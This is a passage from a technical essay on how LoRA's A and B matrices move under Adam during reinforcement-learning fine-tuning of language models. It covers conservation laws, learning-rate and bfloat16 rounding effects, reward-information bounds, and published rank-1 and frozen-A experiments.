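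If the gradient stays fixed over many very small steps, Av grows to cosh(sστ) times A0v after a time τ (steps times learning rate). The length of Bᵀu is then sinh(sστ) times that of A0v, where u is the left singular vector paired with v.

| sστ | Size of B's part, relative to A0v | Growth of Av, relative to A0v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 2.76 |

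Nearly all the learning happens in B at first, and A catches up once B is about as large as A0 in that direction. A real reward gradient changes as the model improves and the set of informative prompts shifts, so the table shows only the order of events.

### A conservation law

The last two columns of the table are linked by cosh² − sinh² = 1, and a more general law holds for any gradient. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, A changes at the rate −sBᵀG and B at the rate −sGAᵀ. Hence

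d(AAᵀ)/dτ = −s(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB) = d(BᵀB)/dτ,

and AAᵀ − BᵀB never changes. Since B starts at zero,

AAᵀ = A0A0ᵀ + BᵀB.

The law holds whether G comes from SFT or from a noisy policy gradient. It implies that B always has a smaller spectral norm (largest singular value) and a smaller Frobenius norm than A. If B grows as large as A0, then A must have grown by a factor of at least √2, which means a drift of at least 0.41. B must therefore be small if A has barely changed.

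*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines on when LoRA can match full fine-tuning, describes the opposite outcome. By the end of full supervised runs on the Tulu3 and OpenThoughts datasets, the B matrices had larger spectral norms than the A matrices. Both factors had the same learning rate, which rules out one explanation. With different rates, the conserved quantity is AAᵀ/η_A − BᵀB/η_B, and a high enough rate for B would let it outgrow A. Weight decay can't explain the result either, since under gradient flow it shrinks the difference between AAᵀ and BᵀB but never reverses its sign. Large steps break the conservation law to some extent, but the more obvious reason is that these runs used Adam, which doesn't follow the gradient.

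Under Adam, every entry of either matrix moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, so the larger matrix can move further in total. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one feed-forward layer has 1,536 inputs and 8,960 outputs, which makes B larger than A. If each entry's steps all have the same sign and the change in A is at right angles to A0, B overtakes A in Frobenius norm once η times the number of steps exceeds 0.0067, which takes 67 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. In a square layer, B would not overtake A under the same assumptions, but it could if B's steps agreed in sign more often than A's. The reported norms don't show which of these happened, but they do show that the conservation law poorly describes LoRA as people usually train it.

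### Why a weak gradient need not mean a small step

For each entry, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares. After a correction for the zero starting values, it changes the entry by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, m and √v both shrink by the same factor and the step stays the same, as long as √v remains well above ε. Scaling the rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation or starting from a tiny B therefore has little direct effect on how fast A moves.

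A begins moving almost at once. With the usual decay constants of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v, and a gradient that is zero at the first step and constant from then on, the second step moves A by 0.74η. If the gradient instead grows steadily because B is growing, √v lags behind it and the steps can reach about 1.7η. As Thinking Machines notes, changes in A have a negligible effect on the adapter while B is very small. So A can move some distance while hardly affecting the model, and a measurement of drift would include all of that distance.

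Adam doesn't remove noise. An entry whose gradient always has the same sign moves by about the learning rate η per step. If the gradient has mean μ and a much larger standard deviation σ_g, the average step is only about ημ/σ_g, and the noise adds a random walk of about η times the square root of the number of steps. Momentum smooths the random walk but doesn't shorten it much over many steps. A weak but consistent reward signal could therefore move A as far as supervised training does, whereas a noisy one leaves A wandering near A0, and the information per episode doesn't determine which happens.

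Sparse gradients also move A more than their frequency suggests. Suppose only one batch in ten gives any gradient, and that gradient always has the same sign and size. The average of m falls to a tenth, but √v falls only to about a third, so A moves at about a third of full speed. After a long quiet period, a single gradient can move an entry by a total of about 32η, because momentum keeps the entry moving for several steps. Liao and Yu prove an upper limit on any single step, whatever the earlier gradients were, which is about 73η with the same constants. Ordinary gradients produce steps far below that limit, but η is still a typical step size, not a strict maximum.

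### Adam also changes the direction

The gradient of A lies in the span of the inputs, but Adam's step generally doesn't. For a single token with input x, each row of the gradient is a multiple of x. Adam divides out the size of each entry, leaving a vector close to the signs of x's entries. If those entries are normally distributed, the vector of signs has a cosine of about 0.80 with x. If a few very large entries dominate x, the cosine is much lower. Adam can therefore move A in directions outside the span of the inputs, so a change in A doesn't by itself prove that the change responds to real inputs.

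A sign step still has a large effect on a row's response to the input x that produced it. The response changes by η times the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, which is about 0.012 for 1,536 normally distributed entries of standard deviation 1 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The typical response of a row of A0 to such an input is 0.58, so about 47 consistent steps on the same token would make the learned response as large as the random one, with a drift of only 0.03.

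In theory, the strength with which A's update responds to the layer's input is proportional to the layer's width for a single token, an exponent of 1. Batches of different tokens can depart from this in either direction. Liao and Yu measured the response in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. At the fifth step, the exponent was 0.31 for the query projections they sampled in the attention blocks and 1.64 for a layer in the last feed-forward block. These runs were supervised, and a policy gradient, with its positive and negative weights, might well give other values.

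Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, approximate Adam with sign steps and measure A's contribution by splitting each change in the adapter's output into three terms. BΔAx comes from moving A, ΔBAx from moving B, and ΔBΔAx from moving both. When A starts random, B starts at zero, and the learning rate is scaled so that the output neither explodes nor stalls, both terms containing ΔA shrink like 1/√r as the rank r grows, so going from rank 16 to rank 256 would cut them to a quarter. Chen and colleagues conclude that A increasingly acts as a fixed random projection and that the learning happens in B.

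This result concerns A's share of one step's effect on the output, not how far A drifts, so it doesn't show that A stays nearly still under Adam. Another result in the same theorem suggests that A does move. Ax grows with the layer's width while A0x does not, so in a wide layer at moderate rank, most of Ax would come from what A has learned. The analysis covers one training example and a fixed number of steps, so it would be a stretch to infer from it that A stays near A0 in a long RLVR run.

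### The timescale of A

If A's entries have standard deviation init_A at the start and each step moves them by about LR_A, A's learning rate, then it takes about

init_A / LR_A

steps to change A substantially. Thinking Machines derives this timescale from an exact symmetry of training with Adam when ε is zero. For any positive p and q, the following changes together leave the course of training the same:

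- divide α by pq
- multiply init_A and LR_A by p
- multiply LR_B, the learning rate for B, by q

A is then p times its old size throughout the run, B is q times its old size, and the smaller α exactly compensates in the product. The change in gradient size does not affect Adam's updates. The behaviour therefore depends on only two combinations of the four settings: α · init_A · LR_B, which sets how fast the model's output changes at the beginning, and init_A / LR_A.

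When ε is not zero, it has to change too. Thinking Machines gives a factor of 1/q, which is right for B. A's gradients change by a factor of 1/p, so A needs an ε scaled by 1/p. Weight decay in AdamW, the common variant of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, needs a similar correction because the shrinkage at each step is proportional to the learning rate. Weight decay usually has a small effect on drift. With a decay constant of 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps, decay alone would give a drift of about 0.1.

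Several popular settings slow A down. LoRA+, which gives B a larger learning rate than A, has the same effect as increasing init_A / LR_A. Raising α does too, if the user lowers both learning rates to keep the size of the updates the same. If A stays near its initial value in such a run, the settings could be as much the reason as the task.

The timescale also differs between layers of the same model. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the original LoRA code and PEFT use a variance of 1/(3·d_in) for A0 by default, so its standard deviation is 1/√(3·d_in). For a layer with 1,536 inputs, this is 0.0147, and the timescale at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is 1,473 steps. A layer with 8,960 inputs starts with smaller entries in A0, and its timescale is 610 steps. If the steps are equally consistent in both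 layers, drift relative to A0 grows 2.4 times as fast in the wider one.

### A worked example

The following figures are arithmetic, not measurements. Take the layer with 1,536 inputs, the default initialization and a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and let every entry of A move by exactly 10⁻⁵ at each of 1,024 steps. If an entry's steps always agree in sign, it moves by 0.01024, and the drift is

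0.01024 / 0.0147 ≈ 0.70.

If the signs are random, the typical movement is √1024 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00032, and the drift is about 0.02. The same run could therefore change A very little or a great deal, depending only on how consistent the signs are.

The table repeats the calculation for other learning rates and run lengths.

| Learning rate | Steps | Drift if signs always agree | Drift if signs are random |
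|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10,400 | 7.1 | 0.07 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,024 | 7.0 | 0.22 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,024 | 70 | 2.2 |

The run of 10,400 steps lasts as long as the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without LoRA. The run of 10,000 steps uses the learning rate and maximum length of the supervised LoRA runs by Liang and colleagues. In a supervised mathematics sweep by Liao and Yu, standard LoRA did best at the highest of these learning rates, with 62.15% correct, compared with 34.74% at 10⁻⁵. The largest values in the "always agree" column are unrealistic, because no gradient keeps its sign while the weights change that much.

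A supervised run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and an RLVR run of the same length at 10⁻⁵ would differ tenfold in drift even if their gradients were equally consistent. The learning rate alone could therefore explain why A ended up closer to A0 after RLVR. A fair comparison needs at least the same sum of learning rates over all optimiser steps. Counting episodes isn't enough, because GRPO often takes several optimiser steps on one batch of answers.

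It is better to match the learning rate and the number of steps separately than to match only their product. A run of 1,024 steps at 10⁻⁴ and one of 10,240 steps at 10⁻⁵ allow the same drift if signs agree, but with random signs the first drifts by 0.22 and the second by 0.07. Matching both may be less restrictive than it sounds, since Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. With a rate carried over unchanged from full fine-tuning, A would move a tenth as far as it could.

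Real gradients lie between the two extremes. If the mean of an entry's gradient is a tenth of its standard deviation, the systematic movement overtakes the random walk after about 100 steps. If the mean is a hundredth of the standard deviation, this takes about 10,000 steps. A short RLVR run could therefore look like pure noise while a longer one with the same settings shows a clear direction, provided the mean doesn't change.

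The same arithmetic applies to the shares that Liao and Yu measured, in which A0 supplied most of the adapter's output. Their language-model runs use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for A unless they state otherwise. Three epochs on 10,000 examples in batches of 16 take 1,875 steps. At that rate, and with their slightly larger A0, A could drift by at most about 0.85 in a layer with 2,048 inputs. The heavy dependence on the seed is therefore probably partly due to A's low learning rate, and the shares would probably differ at 10⁻⁴.

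### When A stands still for numerical reasons

Adam's ε can shrink the updates to A when B is tiny, so an A that hasn't moved isn't always evidence about the reward. After one step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the entries of B are about 10⁻⁵. In a layer with 1,536 outputs and s = 1, the entries of ∇A are then between 0.0004 and 0.015 times the size of those of G, depending on how well B's signs match G's. If the entries of G are around 10⁻⁵, those of ∇A are between 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. At the lower end, ε is larger than √v, and the step shrinks to less than a third of its normal size.

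Liao and Yu give the general form for one token, in which an entry's step is proportional to x_j / (|x_j| + δ), where δ is ε divided by the typical size of the error signal reaching that row. The step halves when δ equals |x_j| and almost vanishes when δ is much larger. But B grows during training, and after a hundred consistent steps it would be a hundred times larger. An ordinary ε therefore delays A at the start of a run, and would keep it still throughout only if the gradients remained extremely small.

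If no group in a batch has mixed rewards, the gradient is zero and only the optimiser's momentum keeps moving A, for the equivalent of about nine more steps. Such batches are rare when prompts are moderately hard. With eight prompts, eight answers each and a 90% success rate, only about one batch in 900 has no mixed group. At a 99% success rate, more than half have none. If A stops moving late in a run, the prompts may have become too easy, which would stop B as well.

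Rounding is the most misleading of these causes because it can stop A from changing while B continues to learn. Many training runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Between 0.0039 and 0.0078, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.00003 apart. Adding 0.00001 to a number in this range moves it less than halfway to the next one, so the result rounds back to the old value. The lost updates don't accumulate between steps, so the same happens at every later step.

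In the example layer, the entries of A0 are spread evenly between −0.0255 and 0.0255. About 85% of them are larger than 0.0039 in absolute value, and steps of 10⁻⁵ never change them. The remaining entries can move but stop when they reach 0.0039. Even if all steps agree in sign, the drift after 1,024 steps is at most about 0.12 instead of 0.70. B starts at zero, where bfloat16 numbers are much closer together, so it trains normally until its entries reach the same threshold. The result looks just like the one expected under the hypothesis that A stays random and B does the learning.

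The share of A's entries that are stuck depends sharply on the learning rate η. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ about 69% of them are stuck, while at 10⁻⁴ full-sized steps change all of them. With A in bfloat16, it would therefore change in a supervised run at 10⁻⁴ but not in a reinforcement-learning run at 10⁻⁵, whatever the gradients are like. Noisy gradients cause more updates to be lost, since many of their steps are smaller than η and are rounded away even for smaller entries.

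Storing Adam's averages in bfloat16 could also let a few large gradients early in a run reduce all later steps. When the gradients become small, v, the average of squared gradients, should shrink by 0.1% per step, but bfloat16 rounds that change away, so v stays near its old peak.

The remedy is to keep A, B and Adam's averages in 32-bit, even if the frozen model is in 16-bit or lower. Thinking Machines says this higher precision is common for training variables. PEFT converts 16-bit adapter weights to 32-bit by default (the autocast_adapter_dtype option). The LoRA recipes in torchtune create the adapter in the precision the user sets for the model, so a bfloat16 run has a bfloat16 A. Frameworks built on PEFT can also convert the adapter back to 16-bit, particularly when the frozen model is quantised, so it is safer to print A's number format after the trainer has started than to rely on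 a default. If most of the larger entries of A after a finished run are exactly the same as in the saved A0, while the smaller ones have changed, rounding is the likely reason.

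## What a one-bit reward and a rank-1 adapter imply

With the same settings, the optimiser can move A a long way or hardly at all, depending on how consistent the gradients are. Thinking Machines explains why LoRA needs so few parameters in reinforcement learning by counting how much information a reward can provide. That count doesn't imply that A has almost nothing to learn and so stays random, as rank-1 adapters show most clearly.

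### How much one episode can teach

For a single episode, the policy gradient is a product,

g = S · Adv, where S = ∇log π(o | q).

The score S is the direction in which to change the weights to make the sampled answer more likely. The model samples its answer without using the checker, so S depends on the current weights, the prompt and chance, but not on the reward function. If the checker rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, a given answer would have the same score, and only its advantage would change.

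Thinking Machines turns this into a bound. Let R be the reward function, which the training process doesn't know in advance, and let "history" stand for the current weights and everything that happened earlier in the run. Multiplying S by Adv can't add information about R, so the gradient g reveals no more about R than S and Adv do together. Since S alone reveals nothing about R, all of that has to come from Adv, and Adv can't convey more than its own entropy H:

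I(g; R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state a value.

When rewards are 0 or 1, each one carries 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%. A model that never succeeds learns nothing, as Thinking Machines points out. GRPO's rescaling doesn't raise the limit of 1 bit per answer. In a group of eight, one answer's advantage can take 15 different values, but all eight advantages are computed from eight binary rewards, so together they carry at most 8 bits.

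In the MATH experiment by Thinking Machines, the model trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the whole run could convey at most 320,000 bits about the reward. A rank-1 LoRA on all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes of DeepSeek-R1-Zero could convey at most 5.3 million bits. For comparison, language models typically have a loss of around one bit per token, so 10,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain roughly 10 million bits, though a model can learn something useful from them without memorising all of that.

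The bound applies to policy gradients, not to reinforcement learning in general. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what happens during an episode could learn much more from each episode.

### Spare capacity doesn't keep A still

By this count, A's parameters may be unnecessary. That rank-1 adapter has about 1.25 million parameters in A and 1.38 million in B. B alone has four times as many parameters as the run has bits, so the adapter would still have enough capacity with A frozen.

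*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence with far smaller adapters. Its method, TinyLoRA, takes the input and output directions of the weight update from the leading singular vectors of the pretrained weights and keeps them fixed. It trains only a short vector of mixing coefficients, which many layers can share. Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same number of parameters reached 83%.

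The adapter's thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. The run comprised about 90,000 episodes (7,500 problems, four answers each, three epochs), so the bound of one bit per episode allowed several hundred times more information than the adapter could store. Much of the ability was presumably in the model already. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and their Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters. The fixed input directions were not random, but training them was evidently unnecessary.

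Parameters that a task doesn't need can still change. If the advantage is either +1 or −1, the one bit determines whether the weights take a step along S, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, or against it. The step is equally long in both cases. In one layer, S is a sum over tokens of an output error times an input activation, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can produce a matrix of rank 1,000. The bound limits how much the sign and weight multiplying S reveal about the reward, but not the size or rank of S.

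How far A drifts has little to do with how much information the reward carries about the task. If a coin toss decides the reward, for example, the run learns nothing about any task, but the advantages aren't zero, so A wanders at random. In the worked example of 1,024 steps, random signs led to a drift of 0.02 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.22 at 10⁻⁴.

In the second case, the only unknown is whether the reward favours long answers or short ones, which is one bit of information. Once the first few episodes have revealed that bit, the rest of the run adds no information. Every later batch may still push the weights in the same direction, because it repeats what the run has already learned. If so, the drift in the same example can reach 0.70 at the lower learning rate.

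The score already contains the layer's activations, so the reward only has to favour some of them over others, not specify a new input direction number by number. Choosing one direction out of a million candidates takes 20 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B adapts 224 matrices, so choosing one direction for each would take about 4,500 bits, a small fraction of 320,000. The bound therefore allows an A full of reward-relevant directions.

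Morris and colleagues describe the noise similarly. Most of the information in a policy gradient's samples is random content unrelated to the reward. They argue that this part cancels over repeated sampling, while the part that correlates with the reward accumulates. That is true of the average update, but the noise also causes a random walk in A, which doesn't cancel.

### The same reward bits, a different movement

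Experimental evidence also suggests that the number of bits doesn't determine how an adapter moves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. They used rank 16, Adam and four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³, with the same prompts and batch size for SFT and GRPO. They also tested two intermediate methods, both trained on the same stored answers from the model itself. One weights each answer by its reward, 1 or 0, and the other subtracts the group's mean reward before weighting.

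These two intermediate methods use the same answers and rewards. Subtracting the mean can only lose information, since it makes all-correct groups indistinguishable from all-wrong ones. But the method that subtracts the mean behaved like GRPO, while the other behaved like SFT. At small learning rates, subtraction made the singular subspaces of the weight update rotate faster. At every learning rate, it concentrated the update on fewer singular directions as training went on, whereas SFT spread the update over more directions at intermediate rates.

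Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model under plain gradient descent. Answers to the same prompt share part of their gradient, which keeps pulling the update in similar directions. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes most of this shared part and leaves the contrasts between answers, so sampling noise has more influence over the direction of each step. A sparse, centred reward can thus make the adapter less steady, even though it carries little information.

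It is less clear how much of this applies to A, because the faster turning shows up mainly in the output directions, which belong to B, and the theorem covers only those. The input directions, which span A's row space, generally turned less than the output directions. When Liu and colleagues started A at zero and B at random values, the order reversed, so the factor that starts at random seems to turn less in both kinds of training. Liu and colleagues compared each checkpoint with step 5, not with A0, and show the overlaps only as curves averaged over layers. Their study is the closest published comparison between the two kinds of training, but it doesn't report how far A drifts.

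### One random input direction

At rank 1, A has a single row a, B has a single column b, and the adapter adds

s b (a · x), with s = α/r

to the layer's output. Whatever the layer's input contains, the adapter receives one number per token. B can only decide in which direction to push and how strongly, in proportion to that number.

A random a is nearly at right angles to any given direction v. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the cosine between them is typically about 1/64 (the square root of 1/d_in), an angle of 89.1°. The chance that the cosine exceeds 0.1 is less than one in a billion.

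Now suppose the task needs the layer to push its output along some direction u in proportion to v · x. With a frozen and b chosen as well as possible, the share of the needed change that the adapter recovers is

(E[(v · x)(a · x)])² / (E[(v · x)²] E[(a · x)²]),

where E is the average over tokens. This is the squared correlation between the number the task needs and the number the adapter has, calculated without subtracting the means. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it equals the squared cosine, or 0.02%. B can't repair this by growing, because for every unit of a · x that comes from v, measured in squared length, there are 4,095 units from directions that have nothing to do with the task, and a larger b amplifies them all.

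Moving a by very little already helps. A turn of less than one degree towards v doubles the adapter's response along it. To recover half of the needed change, however, a has to turn by 45°. For comparison, suppose that every row of A changes along v by δ times its own length. With equally varied inputs, and leaving out the small component along v that A0 has by chance, the recovered share is

rδ² / (1 + rδ²).

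Recovering half takes a drift of 1 at rank 1, 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.06 at rank 256. At higher ranks, B can add up small changes in many rows of A, as in the earlier rank-16 example. A rank-1 adapter has only one row, so it gains more from moving A and has to move it further. This is consistent with the earlier result that A's contribution to each training step shrinks as rank increases.

The scaling factor s = α/r also makes the raw gradient larger at low rank. With α fixed at 32, s is 32 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 16, although Adam's normalisation cancels most of that difference.

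A random vector a is more useful on real activations than these figures suggest, because a few directions carry much of the inputs' length. The table shows how much a frozen random vector a recovers on average when v is one of those directions and the rest of the inputs' squared length is spread evenly.

| Share of the inputs' squared length along v | Average share of the change recovered |
|---|---|
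| 1/4,096 (all directions equal) | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 67% |

At rank 1, how much of the change is recovered depends heavily on the random draw of a. In the 50% row, about a quarter of draws recover less than a tenth of the change, and about a third recover more than half. Each adapted matrix has its own draw, so layers whose draws recover more may compensate for the others.

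Most of the out-of-context reasoning adapters discussed earlier added the same vector at every token. If all tokens share a component along the dominant direction, almost any a is enough for an adapter that only has to do this.

A task is harder if it calls for a response at some tokens and not at others. If all inputs are mostly alike, the values of a · x are too, including at tokens where the adapter should do nothing. A random a then helps only if the needed signal correlates with the inputs' component along one of the large directions. For example, if v · x has a correlation of 0.8 with the component that dominates a · x, the adapter can recover up to 64% of the change, even if the inputs have only a small component along v. Without such a correlation, training has to change the direction of a.

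*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rank-1 part of the weight updates from full-parameter reinforcement learning recovers much of the gain in reasoning. One input direction per matrix may therefore be enough, but that direction was found by training, and a random one would be almost orthogonal to it.

### What rank-1 runs have achieved

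Thinking Machines trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and MATH with a simple policy gradient that subtracts the group's mean reward. With the best learning rate for each setting, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining includes data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. On DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, they used Qwen3-8B-base, and the learning curves of LoRA runs at different ranks were almost identical to that of full fine-tuning.

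Hugging Face repeated the Thinking Machines recipe in the documentation of TRL, its library for training language models with methods such as reinforcement learning. A rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3-3B was trained for 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while full fine-tuning used 10⁻⁶. The average training reward followed the same curve in both runs. This is a fairly weak replication because the documentation gives no score on held-out problems for the comparison.

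In a layer with 2,048 inputs, 500 steps at that rate allow a drift of at most about 0.39. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, this drift would recover no more than 13% of a change along one direction, and far less if the gradients were noisy. If the adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning did, it probably relied on dominant input directions or on combining many layers. It may also be that neither run needed to change the model much.

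Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, report an even better result for rank 1. They trained Qwen3-8B-base with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. Accuracy was 79.29% at both rank 1 and rank 4, 76.2% at rank 16 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128. Low rank therefore didn't reduce accuracy with Qwen, though using a single recipe for all ranks may have favored the low ones. The full sweep over ranks used one seed, and the reward included penalties for badly formed answers, so it wasn't strictly one bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, their best LoRA reached only 2.7%.

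They also applied their adapters in bfloat16. If the trained copy of A was in that format too, and the learning rate was near 10⁻⁵, rounding would have kept most of A's entries from changing. The rank-1 result would then be evidence that a nearly frozen random a can work, but confirming this would require checking the saved weights.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, calling rank 1 a bottleneck. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, for 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. By default they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups whose rewards are all the same. The table gives their overall percentage score on six mathematics benchmarks next to the unweighted mean of the six average accuracies they list.

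| Run | Overall score as reported | Plain mean of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| Rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| Rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Rank 32, GRPO instead of DAPO | 40.5 | 34.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |

Rank 1 comes last among the DAPO runs on both measures. But the overall scores are about six points above the plain means for every trained model and only four points above for the untrained one. By the plain means, the untrained model matches rank 32 and beats rank 1 by two points. Switching from DAPO to GRPO at rank 32 lowers scores as much as reducing the rank to 1, and rank 32 does worse than rank 16. Two-point differences are hard to interpret here, particularly because even full fine-tuning gained little.

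The parameter count for rank 1 is also puzzling. Yin and colleagues report 0.0015% of the model, but their 1.55% for rank 32 implies about 0.048% for rank 1 if both adapters covered the same layers. The figure may be a misprint. If it isn't, the rank-1 adapter covered only a small part of the layers, and the run is weak evidence about the effect of rank.

The geometry may also help explain the poor result. In a layer with 1,536 inputs, these settings allow a drift of at most about 0.70. If noise keeps the drift along v to a tenth of that, rank 1 recovers about 0.5% of a change along one direction and rank 16 about 7%. A learning rate too low to move A much would therefore hurt rank 1 most. Thinking Machines chose the best rate for each rank, while Yin and colleagues don't report a separate search for rank 1. But the TRL run used the same rate for half as many steps and showed no shortfall,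 so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues also found that a frozen A at rank 32 did about as well as a trained one, which fits the geometry because 32 random directions capture more of a change than one does.

Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) found in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* that rank 8 lagged behind rank 256 for several small models, in runs that were limited to 24 hours on one GPU and often lasted fewer than 300 steps. They didn't test rank 1, and two of their other models became unstable at rank 256. If A has to turn first, one would expect slow learning at low rank, but these runs don't show that this caused the lag.

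If information were the main constraint, a reward with more bits per episode should require a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student report by Gernitis from a Stanford course, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three seeds. With a reward for the final answer only, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning 55.3%. With a teacher model scoring every token, the figures were 42.7% and 42.0%. The runs lasted only 100 steps with 16 answers each, so they were unlikely to exhaust a rank-1 adapter's capacity, and the test of 100 problems was unlikely to reveal a small difference.

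A rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning on some mathematics tasks, but not reliably across models and recipes. Neither outcome shows what happened to a. In a successful run, training may have turned a towards a useful direction, or its random initial direction may have been good enough. At rank 1, a single cosine per layer between a and its saved initial value would show how far it turned, but none of these rank-1 studies reports that cosine.

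## Reinforcement learning with the down-projection frozen

A good score from a rank-1 run doesn't show whether training had to change A's direction. A more direct test is to freeze A at its initial value and train only B. If the score falls well below that of ordinary LoRA, the changes to A must have been useful. If it doesn't fall, the adapter can do without them, though A might still have changed if it had been trained. Only one published study appears to have compared a frozen random A with a trained one under a verifiable reward. A few others set A to directions taken from the pretrained weights and froze it there.

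### LoRA-FA, LoRA+ and VeRA

Yin and colleagues made this comparison in their survey of adapters, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and DAPO recipe as in their rank experiments. They trained on about 17,400 mathematics questions with eight sampled answers per question, and each adapter had rank 32. Three of their methods bear on A:

- LoRA-FA keeps the random A and trains B. It was designed to save memory: the gradient for B depends on Ax but not on x itself, and at rank 32 Ax is only 32 numbers per token instead of 1,536.
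- LoRA+ trains both factors but gives B a higher learning rate.
- VeRA freezes a random A and a random B, which many layers share. It trains only two vectors of scaling factors per layer, one for the r entries of Ax and one for the d_out entries of the output.

The memory saving can be small. For Qwen2.5-7B at rank 64, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth measured peak memory of 17.2 GiB with A frozen and 17.7 GiB with both factors trained, though their setup recomputes activations in the backward pass instead of storing them.

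The table gives the accuracies in percent, with the number of problems in brackets. The last row is the unweighted mean of the six benchmarks, which again differs from the overall score Yin and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Untrained | LoRA | LoRA-FA | LoRA+ | VeRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 32.4 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 34.9 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 22.2 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
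| AMC 2023 (40) | 69.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 | 68.8 |
| HMMT (30) | 9.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 72.0 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Minerva (272) | 14.2 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 17.0 |
| Overall, as reported | 40.5 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Plain mean | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 38.8 |

LoRA-FA is half a point ahead of LoRA on the reported score and 0.3 points ahead on the plain mean. Neither difference is evidence that LoRA-FA is better. Each benchmark score is an average over 32 sampled answers per problem, or 4 for MATH-500 and Minerva. If the same two models were sampled repeatedly, the difference in their plain means would have a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points. Training adds more noise, and Yin and colleagues give a random seed for the evaluation but don't say how many times they trained each adapter. An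 ordinary LoRA run with batches of 32 instead of 128 scored 43.0, the same as LoRA-FA.

Yin and colleagues may have measured the training noise by accident. Their comparison of learning rates lists LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ a second time, with a score of 29.2% on AIME 2024 instead of 33.2%. If this is a second run with the same settings, repeating the run lowered the score on that benchmark as much as freezing A did. But every figure in that row matches the row for rsLoRA, a variant with a different scaling factor, so it could also be a copying error.

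A bigger problem is that the ordinary LoRA run learned little. The whole adapter added at most 2 points, so freezing half of it can't reduce the gain by much.

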